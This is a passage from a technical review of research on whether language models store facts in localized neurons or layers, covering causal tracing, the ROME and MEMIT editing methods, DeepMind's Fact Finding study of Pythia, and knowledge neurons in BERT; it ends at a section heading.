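The restoration and severing tests by Choe and colleagues disagreed widely about early attention in Qwen models. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layer where the restoration effect was most concentrated lowered that effect by 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layer lowered it by 84%. In the DeepSeek model built on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the reductions were 0% and 84%.

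Choe and colleagues' explanation was that information can get around a blocked attention layer by another path, but their results also fit a different explanation. Early attention outputs in a clean run carry information about which name is in the prompt. Restoring them in a corrupted run gives the later MLP layers the subject's identity, and those layers can then supply the fact. Severing the MLP layers would stop this, while severing another attention layer mostly would not. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token names, which attention does not have to assemble from pieces, and early attention still mattered more in Qwen than in GPT. But an attention head at the name's position can also read the name's own token, so even in this test attention may be passing on the subject's identity.

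The results across their larger set of 17 models are less consistent than the main finding. In the restoration test, both attention and MLP layers played a role across the Qwen family. In the test that zeroed whole outputs, early attention was central in most of the Qwen models. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in that test, unlike the other Llama models. They compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

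Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token were the main site of recall and early attention was a secondary one. They found the same main site in Llama 3 and in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and broader, even when Park and Jo compared only facts that both kinds of model completed with similar confidence. The early MLP site therefore also appears in models other than the GPT models of 2022, but recall concentrates there more sharply in some models than in others.

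### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights at the traced site store facts by trying to rewrite those facts. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes only the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP layer. It treats the matrix as a memory in which a key vector $\mathbf{k}$ retrieves a value vector $W\mathbf{k}$. The key is the pattern of activation over all the neurons in the layer, whereas in the account by Geva and colleagues each neuron has its own key.

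To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name after 50 different snippets of text. Next it searches for a value $\mathbf{v}_*$, an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Then it updates the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

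The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying the new matrix by $\mathbf{k}_*$ gives exactly $\mathbf{v}_*$. For any other key $\mathbf{k}$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}$, which is small if the two keys have little in common after $C^{-1}$ down-weights the directions that most keys share. The change has rank one because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. In GPT-2 XL, 8,000 numbers can describe this change, but it can alter all of the roughly ten million entries in the matrix. A successful ROME edit is therefore not evidence that a few neurons hold the fact. Using $C$ also presupposes shared storage, since other facts would not need protection if they did not use the same matrix.

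On 7,500 invented facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one essentially every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. Meng and colleagues also tested similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. For these, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 78.1% of the time before the edits and 75.4% afterwards, compared with 40.4% after ordinary finetuning, which retrains one layer on the new statement. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. The edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

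Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and several token positions. On average, it did best at the last token of the name, and generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to where the traces peaked. They took this as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. But they compared two averages, so the result could not show whether the trace of an individual fact pointed to the best layer for editing that fact.

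ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) later introduced MEMIT, which changes many facts at once, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They reasoned that if a range of MLP layers recalls facts jointly, an edit should use the whole range, so they spread each change about equally over six layers of GPT-J. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, up from 26.4%, and its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed. When the same 10,000 edits were made one after another with ROME, it answered 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly. MEMIT also differs from ROME in solving for all the changes together, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using more layers.

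### Does the trace of a fact predict where to edit it?

If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work better in layers where its trace is strong. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9, but many of the traces peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME and MEMIT still changed these facts successfully.

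They edited each fact separately at nine layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the strength of the trace was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.947), the strength of the trace alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

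To test whether every fact is spread so thinly that any edit changes part of it, Hase and colleagues looked separately at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, adding the trace raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and a ten-layer window, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

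Inserting a false answer might simply be the wrong kind of edit for this test. They therefore compared five editing tasks, some of them closer to what causal tracing does, using ROME, MEMIT and finetuning of one layer or five. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that the trace added to R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
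| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the name | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even with noise on the name | 0.032 |

Even in fact forcing, which copies the set-up of causal tracing, the trace explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in edit success. Always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using the traces to choose a layer. An edit can lower the probability of "Spain" by adding something that counteracts it, without changing the weights that produce it. This could explain the erasure result, which is perhaps the most surprising because removing a fact would seem to require finding it.

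### How much was left for tracing to predict

The contrast between 0.947 and 0.016 is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28, where an edit could hardly have worked. ROME changes what the MLP layer outputs at the name, and after the last layer no attention head remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt. If every edit had scored 1 at the other eight layers and 0 at layer 28, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.31. The errors that Hase and colleagues report for their regressions imply an actual figure of about 0.32. The effect of layer choice in this regression is therefore mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest. At the other layers nearly all edits succeed, so no measure of a fact's location could predict much. The same problem limits what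 can be concluded from the correlation of −0.13 at layer 6.

The other results are more informative because the choice of layer leaves more variation for the trace to explain. For ROME's success on paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.279, and adding the trace raised it to 0.303. For an overall score that averages success on the prompt, on paraphrases and on similar subjects, R² rose from 0.620 to 0.629, and at most layers edits did slightly worse where the trace was stronger. With finetuning in place of ROME, the choice of layer explained about three quarters of the variation in rewrite scores, and the trace added 0.002 to R². Neither layer nor trace predicted how well edits left similar subjects alone, so that score isn't evidence either way.

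The ceiling therefore explains the size of the headline contrast but not the failure of tracing to predict edits. Tracing predicted edits best for fact forcing with finetuning of five layers, where it accounted for about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained. That is more than "3.2%" suggests, but the relationship is still weak.

Later work supports the view that the best layer depends much more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, and compared the best layer for each fact with a single fixed layer. On the invented facts that Meng and colleagues had used, the fixed layer in GPT-2 XL scored 98.7%, against 100% for the layer chosen fact by fact. The largest gaps were on a set of biographical texts, where the fixed layer in GPT-2 XL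 scored 82.6% and the fact-by-fact choice scored 89.0%. This comparison favors the fact-by-fact choice, because it is made after the results for every layer are known. Good layers were at different depths in different models but were largely the same across datasets.

In the same tests on the biographical texts, the layer that causal tracing recommended for GPT-2 XL scored 68.9%. Datta and colleagues found that causal tracing still beat a random choice of layer. Researchers still use it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B for its edits, and *Moir* (2026) used it to pick a range of layers in each of six models. In *Moir*, the causal tracing peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This training more likely changed how the model uses its existing facts than moved them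 six layers up.

### Why an edit can work where the trace is weak

One of the two interpretations Hase and colleagues offer for their result is that causal tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where representations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. On this view, the traces may be accurate, but a successful edit can't confirm them.

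The other hypothesis is about storage: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in a layer that plays no part in recalling a fact could then override what other layers have contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 4 to 9 together add 10 points to "Seattle" through the residual stream. An edit at layer 15 that adds 20 points to "Paris" would outweigh this without changing the weights that favor "Seattle".

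Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues questioned this because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so the layer where information enters the residual stream should matter. Both groups cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues. Meng and colleagues took it to show that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues took it to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage. These interpretations need not conflict, since swapping neighboring layers is a much smaller change than swapping distant ones.

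*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more specific mechanism for such overrides. A rank-one edit has approximately the same effect as pushing a layer's activations along a single direction. When one component of a network passes information to a later one, the MLP layers in between are likely to contain a direction that can change that information, even if those layers normally play no part in it. In tests on factual recall, pushing along such a direction made the model much more confident in a false answer, but replacing the layer's whole activation did not. The push could therefore change the answer through a layer whose ordinary activity did not determine it.

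Both interpretations, and this mechanism, are compatible with a fact being stored in only a few layers. They imply only that a successful edit doesn't show which layers those are. There are two other reasons to expect edits to succeed at many layers. Recall may take several steps, and an edit could intercept any of them. An edit can also add a new entry to a linear memory regardless of how the existing entries are arranged.

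### Successful edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much a successful edit shows about location. They studied the truthfulness of Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by pushing the outputs of those heads in the direction of truth. Wang and Veitch confirmed that the same procedure worked much worse at 16 randomly chosen heads. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 million.

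The procedure derived its edits from the same activations it had used to select the heads, which could have given those heads an unfair advantage and made the evidence for a location look stronger than it was. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at any given set of heads. At the 16 selected heads, the best edit worked about as well as one trained across all 1,024 heads, but the best edit at 16 random heads often did just as well. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had stood out in the original selection.

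They concluded that a successful localized edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behavior. They argued that such a claim requires showing at least that editing the location works better than editing a random one, and for some purposes that the location is unique or necessary.

Wang and Veitch's experiment can't settle where facts are stored. Truthfulness is a general tendency that affects answers to many questions, so it might have no particular location even if individual facts do. Wang and Veitch also edited attention heads, whereas ROME edits MLP layers. And the 16 selected heads kept a slight advantage when they scored the model on multiple-choice questions instead of on the text it generated.

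Figures from Hase and colleagues show that ROME could make GPT-J give a new answer when applied at nearly any layer, so success on the edited prompt alone is almost no evidence of where the old answer came from. Success on paraphrases varied more between layers. This is some evidence that the model is more likely to use a new fact in other wordings if the fact is written into the middle layers, but it is not evidence that training stored the original fact there.

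## Evidence from following one lookup neuron by neuron

Neither causal tracing nor ROME shows how many neurons a fact depends on. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to find out by analyzing one simple lookup in *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from Google DeepMind (December 2023). They narrowed the lookup to about 50,000 neurons in five MLP layers but could not explain how those neurons perform it.

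They studied Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, and asked it whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose facts about people because a single name token rarely identifies anyone. The name Adam Smith shares one token with Adam Driver and the other with Will Smith, so a model has to combine the tokens before it can retrieve anything about the person. They also guessed that large models store more facts than they have neurons, and so expected facts to share neurons.

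Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an incomplete fact such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From several thousand athletes, the researchers kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. A few lucky guesses may have passed this filter. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 of the athletes and picked one of three sports at random, it would guess correctly for about 333, though it would often be too unsure to reach 50%.

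### Cutting the circuit down

The Google DeepMind team worked backward from the output. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced the output of each attention head and MLP layer, one at a time, with its output for an athlete who plays a different sport, and let the change affect only the final scores. Few components had much effect, and the heads that did mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important head was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16, with layers numbered from 0). It copies the sport from the name to the end of the prompt, and it also writes the sport back into the residual stream at the name, where other important heads read it.

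A head that attends to one token applies a fixed linear map to the vector there. By combining L16H20's map with the vocabulary vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football", the team built a linear probe, a formula that turns the vector at the name into three scores. They then removed more and more of the model, usually by replacing a component's output with its average, and checked how often the right sport still had the highest score:

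| Remaining parts | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% |
| Layers 0 to 15 at the name, then the probe | 98% |
| Layers 0 to 6 at the name, then the probe | about 90% |
| Name alone as the prompt, no attention after layer 1, probe after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the probe after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

The whole model scores 100% only because the team selected athletes whose sports it identified correctly. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, and a probe trained only on the name's token vectors reached about 50%, so even the smallest version looks up many of the athletes' sports.

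The team had to keep attention in layers 0 and 1, because it brings the first name to the position of the surname. For two-token names, they could reduce everything before layer 2 to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 turned this sum into the right sport for 86% of athletes with these names. The rest of the study tried to explain these five layers.

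The layer where the lookup ends is partly a matter of choice. The team could have stopped at almost any layer from 4 to 15, since accuracy rose fairly steadily as they included more layers and the gains only began to shrink around layer 5. They believed that the MLP layers after layer 6 only amplify the signal for a sport that earlier layers have already found. But scaling up the scores for all three sports would not change which one is highest, so the rise in accuracy from 85% to 94% suggests that the later layers also correct some answers.

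The probe could read the sport at the name almost as well when the prompt contained only the name. So in this model, the model looks up the sport whenever the name appears, and later heads determine whether it affects the answer. Nanda and colleagues also cite work in which those heads extracted the sport even when the question was about something else.

### Two hypotheses about the five layers

A sum of two token vectors is a poor key for looking up facts. A neuron that reads it receives an amount $a$ from the first name and an amount $b$ from the surname, and fires if the total exceeds some threshold $t$. Suppose it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who are basketball players:

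$$a_{\text{Michael}} + b_{\text{Jordan}} > t, \qquad a_{\text{Tim}} + b_{\text{Duncan}} > t$$

The four amounts add up to more than $2t$. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same four amounts between them, so the total for at least one of those names must also exceed $t$, and the neuron wrongly fires for that name. The Google DeepMind team tested two ideas about how the model handles this.

According to the first, single-step detokenization, the model tolerates the errors. (Detokenization means turning several tokens into one concept.) In its simplest form, each athlete would have one neuron that computes

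$$\max(0,\; m + j - 1)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, and the fact would be as localized as a fact can be. The team tested a version with shared storage, in which each neuron recognizes many athletes and many neurons recognize each athlete. Any one neuron makes mistakes, but each athlete activates a different combination, so the neurons reinforce one another on the right facts and their errors mostly cancel. Each neuron reads the name tokens directly and writes every known fact about the athletes it recognizes. A single layer could do all of this.

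The other idea, hash and lookup, needs at least two steps. In computing, a hash function turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. Early layers would do the same to names, giving Michael Jordan a vector that has almost nothing in common with those of Michael Smith or Tim Jordan. Neurons in later layers could then respond to the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to the one for Michael Duncan. The facts would be in the later layers, and different facts about one person could depend on different neurons, such as one for basketball players and another for people who play for a Chicago team.

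The team stated both hypotheses in an extreme form so that experiments could refute them, and did not expect either to be exactly right.

### Evidence against a single step

If every neuron reads the name tokens directly, the five layers should not depend on one another's output. To test this, the team cut the path from each MLP layer to each later one by replacing its signal with an average, while leaving the path to the attention heads intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut paths that started at layer 2. The drop was clearer in the probabilities than in the share of correct answers. This is expected when many components add to one total, because losing one lowers the total, usually without changing which sport scores highest.

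This result rules out only the simplest version. Layer 2 might change every name in the same fixed way, for example by doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might rely on that change. Cutting the path would then do damage even though layer 2 had not looked anything up.

A more direct test measured whether the neurons that write the sport also do the work of combining the two names. The team defined the non-linear excess of a neuron, which for Michael Jordan is

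$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{all other names})$$

where $E$ is the neuron's average activation on those names. A neuron that fires only for the full name scores $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. One that fires for any Michael or any Jordan scores $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and one that just adds up evidence from the two names scores 0. The averages came from pairing about 100 first names with about 100 surnames.

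For each neuron, the team computed this quantity before and after the neuron applies its nonlinear function, the only step at which it can combine the names itself. They weighted each increase by how strongly the neuron's output reaches L16H20, then compared the sum with the total excess in the final sport score. Under single-step detokenization, the two should be about equal. The median ratio of the sum to the excess was about 23%, which suggests that many of the neurons that write the sport pass on combinations already made by earlier layers.

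The exact figure matters less than the fact that it is far from 100%. The team described the test as a difference of differences of differences and said it involved many subjective choices, such as ignoring neurons whose excess went from negative to near zero. They reported that the result was robust to those choices, and the ratio stayed far from 100% when they tried including those neurons.

### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

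Single-step detokenization also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact the model knows about a person, because recognizing the name is the same task whichever fact comes next. The team tested this with the nine facts about Michael Jordan in the Google DeepMind list: his sport, college, draft year, team, league, shirt number, the year he played at the Olympics, the team he owned and the film he starred in. They set each neuron in the five layers to its average value at "Jordan", one neuron at a time, and recorded how the log probability of each correct answer changed. Then, for each of the 36 pairs of facts, they correlated the two sets of effects across all the neurons.

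The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. Even his sport and his league, which are obviously connected, did not depend on the neurons in a similar way.

This is evidence against the idea that spreading facts over many neurons must tie them together. Each of the nine facts may depend on many neurons, but the neurons that matter most for his college mostly differ from the ones that matter most for his sport. This resembles the fragmented file on a disk more than Ramsey's picture of Network A, in which every answer depends on the same weights.

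However, the facts could share neurons even if the correlation is low. Suppose that disabling four neurons one at a time changes the first fact's log probability by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the second's by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The correlation is zero, though every neuron affects both facts. Scatter plots of the real effects also showed no apparent relation, but they don't establish how many neurons the facts share.

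The overlap may matter less for Ramsey's question than it seems. In the invented example, if the effects add, disabling the first two neurons together changes the first fact by +2 and does not change the second. So facts that share all their neurons can still be separable, as long as the neurons affect them in different proportions. It is unknown whether the effects add in Pythia, and the team warned that other neurons may compensate when one is disabled.

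The comparison also covers only facts about Jordan. The neurons that help supply his college might also supply the colleges of hundreds of other people. If so, removing his college through those neurons would affect theirs too. The study does not compare the same fact across different athletes, which would test this.

Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the posts, suggested an experiment that would come closer: retrain the five layers to change one athlete's sport while keeping the others, penalize every change to the weights, and see which weights changed. Nanda replied that this couldn't show whether training had rewritten the fact or added a new one in another layer that cancels it. That is a good objection to using the experiment to find where the original fact is stored. It is a weaker objection to using it to learn whether one belief can change while the rest stay the same, as in the story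 of Henry and the car keys, because either kind of change would show that.

### How much of hash and lookup survives

The low correlations fit hash and lookup, in which each fact about a person can have its own neurons. But the strict form of that hypothesis, in which early layers only scramble names, failed other tests. If it were true, a probe could not read the sport from the residual stream until the lookup began, and accuracy would then jump. The team trained a new probe after each layer on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. Accuracy started at about 50% and rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling should also affect all names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for the names of known athletes than for made-up combinations of the same first names and surnames. The difference was already present in layer 1, before the five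 layers.

The measurements supported one prediction, that the layers do more than add a separate contribution from each name. If a layer only did that, the midpoint of its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would be the same as the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between the two midpoints on a scale where 0 means the layer keeps this structure and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary unknown ones. Most of the five layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. In the residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

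Any nonlinear layer breaks this structure to some extent, so the team also ran the test with randomly shuffled weights and got scores of only 0.2 to 0.4. Training has therefore made the layers better at separating a full name from its parts. But neurons that recognize full names in a single step would also produce higher scores, so this result doesn't favor one hypothesis over the other.

The team was left with a weaker version, in which early layers mostly separate the names but also begin to identify the sport, and later layers strengthen that identification. They thought the evidence broadly supported this version but admitted that it was extremely hard to refute. It excludes very little because it allows every layer to do some of both jobs.

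### The baseball neuron

One neuron that stood out, neuron 6045 in layer 5, tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Its ROC AUC was 89.3%, which means that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time. Its output also pushes the answer towards baseball through L16H20.

Fixing the neuron at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero instead raised the loss to 0.559. Loss is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so these three losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57%. These are large effects for one neuron among 50,000, but the model still usually favored the right sport without it.

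The neuron responds partly to the same direction that it writes, so it amplifies evidence for baseball that earlier layers have produced. Removing that direction and two related ones from its input lowered its ROC AUC only from 88.7% to 83%, so it also uses other information about the name.

They then tried to show that the neuron recognizes individual players. They removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, and the neuron still had an ROC AUC of about 60%, where chance is 50%. They later decided that this proved little. If every vector contains a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the other athletes' vectors don't capture that direction perfectly, and some of it survives the removal.

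The baseball neuron makes one attribute more localized than the rest of the lookup, but it does not localize any single fact. It helps recall the sport of every baseball player, so disabling it weakens recall of all those facts at once. By contrast, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each give access to facts about one entity. The baseball neuron is also not specific to baseball, since on Wikipedia text it responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

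### Does memorization leave any structure to find?

The Google DeepMind team then argued that their failure was to be expected. They define pure memorization as a task in which known examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. By contrast, an image classifier can use edges, which appear in many images and help it classify new ones. The team calls widely shared properties like edges macrofeatures, and properties specific to one example, such as being LeBron James, microfeatures.

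They argue that if a macrofeature helped to predict the answer, the network could generalize from it, and the task would not be pure memorization. In a pure memorization task, the intermediate steps can therefore represent only macrofeatures that don't help, such as having the first name George, or mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron's activation might be 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and some other value for everyone else. The full list of these values describes the neuron exactly, and the whole network is a sum of such lists. But this description is just a lookup table, with no meaningful steps between the name and the answer.

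The conclusion is too strong without the further premise that the network saves space by making neurons serve many facts. The lack of general rules doesn't by itself make a memory unreadable. A network with one neuron per athlete would also solve a pure memorization task, and its intermediate steps would be easy to understand, since each would stand for a single athlete, such as LeBron James. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this possibility elsewhere and set it aside because it uses neurons inefficiently.

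It also isn't direct evidence about whether facts are stored separately, because a memory can lack meaningful intermediate steps and still keep its entries separate. In a printed telephone directory, for example, no rule connects names with numbers, yet a printer can correct one number without changing the others.

However, even arbitrary facts can leave some structure. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, a linear map for each relation was enough to read the attribute from a subject's embedding. This structure lies in how several facts about one subject fit together, so a study of one relation could hardly reveal it. But Nanda and colleagues trained toy networks to map pairs of integers to random labels and found the networks no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though the researchers knew every stored fact.

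The sports task is not pure memorization, because some surnames reveal the sport and a name's cultural origin may offer a hint. The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers have to memorize exceptions like "children". The team doubted that hints from names could explain anything close to the model's accuracy.

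### One relation and 1,500 athletes

Nanda and colleagues said they had too little data for the problem. With 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons, many different explanations of the neurons could fit the same results. They expected Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts, and most of what these neurons do is probably unrelated to sport. A neuron that looks like noise in this task might have a clear role in another.

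Another limit is that they studied only one relation in one model. Their finding about the number of layers, at least, seems to hold more widely. Hochman and colleagues examined many relations in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and found that most facts needed processing by more than one layer. That work compared whole layers, so it doesn't show whether those facts are also spread over many neurons, or whether facts about the same person depend on different neurons.

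Failing to find an explanation is weaker evidence than the tests that refuted specific ideas. Nanda and colleagues tested two hypotheses, which came largely from Nanda's intuition, and spent six or seven person-months on the project. They had not tried sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They doubted these would have been enough, because knowing which directions carry meaning does not explain how thousands of neurons compute them. They suspected the lookup might be impossible to interpret, but wrote that they were "nowhere near the point where we can confidently rule it out".

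About a year later, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had helped move him away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. He still regarded the circuit analysis as one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased, and he noted that few researchers had built on it. The DeepMind team later announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and turned to problems with more immediate practical use.

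## Evidence from searches for neurons that stand for one fact or one entity

The baseball neuron that Nanda and colleagues found helps with every baseball player the model knows. Other researchers have searched more narrowly, for a few neurons that hold one fact or a single neuron that responds to one person or place. These searches provide the most direct evidence for localization, because anyone can test the results by switching off the named neurons.

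### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neuron". They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They gave each of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons an attribution score, measured at the blank. If $a$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets that activation to $w$, the score is

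$$\mathrm{Attr} = a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha = P(a) - P(0)$$

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and shows that the score is roughly how much the probability would drop if this one neuron were set to zero.

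A neuron can also score highly because it helps with grammar or reacts to a particular word in the prompt. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" filtered out such neurons by using almost nine wordings per fact on average. For each wording, it kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth as high as the top one, and then only those shared by most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

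The count of four neurons per fact is mostly a result of the method. Dai and colleagues first required a neuron to be identified for 70% of a fact's wordings, then adjusted this threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. If they had aimed for about 40 neurons, they would probably have found about 40. The case for localization therefore depends on what the chosen neurons do.

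Setting the neurons identified for a fact to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 60% would fall to about 43%. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Some drop was expected, because the score picks out neurons whose loss lowers the probability. But on average, more than two thirds of the probability remained without the neurons that supposedly held the fact. Other neurons may hold the rest of the fact, or a duplicate set may take over.

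A test on web text depends less on how the researchers selected the neurons. To test the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, they hid the word "Dublin" in sentences that mention both places. The neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. These activations were among the highest and lowest, but the examples suggest that the neurons respond to the relation as well as to the two names.

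Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting the output vectors of about four neurons per fact. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control, however, because many are almost inactive on any given prompt, so rewriting their output vectors changes little.

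### The same search applied to grammar

Finding a few neurons for a fact is less remarkable if the same search also finds a few for things that are not facts, such as grammatical agreement. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search to BERT's choice between "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They searched separately for each of 283 combinations of a determiner (a word like "this" or "those") and a noun. One neuron in layer 9, counting from 0, came up in every search with the plural determiners "these" and "those". Another, in layer 10, came up in 93% of the searches with the singular "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither came up in searches with determiners of the opposite grammatical number.

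Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. Niu and colleagues also adjusted the threshold to find between two and five neurons, so their count is open to the same objection. But they also measured how similar the patterns of scores were for different prompts, which requires no threshold, and the results for grammar and facts fell in the same range. By this method, the evidence that BERT localizes individual facts is no stronger than the evidence that it localizes a rule covering thousands of nouns.

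The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but does not require them, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This conclusion is more about what counts as knowledge than about where information is stored, since a pattern of word co-occurrence could be as localized as a fact.

Their results on changing the model's answers bear more directly on location, and show that the neurons influence an answer but the rest of the network usually determines it. After they suppressed the neurons, BERT still chose the grammatical word in at least 94% of cases on each of four sets of sentences. The largest change was from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cited another group's evaluation, in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded at most 47.9% of the time, in T5-XL, and as little as 1.7%,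 in GPT-J.

### Neurons that follow the wording

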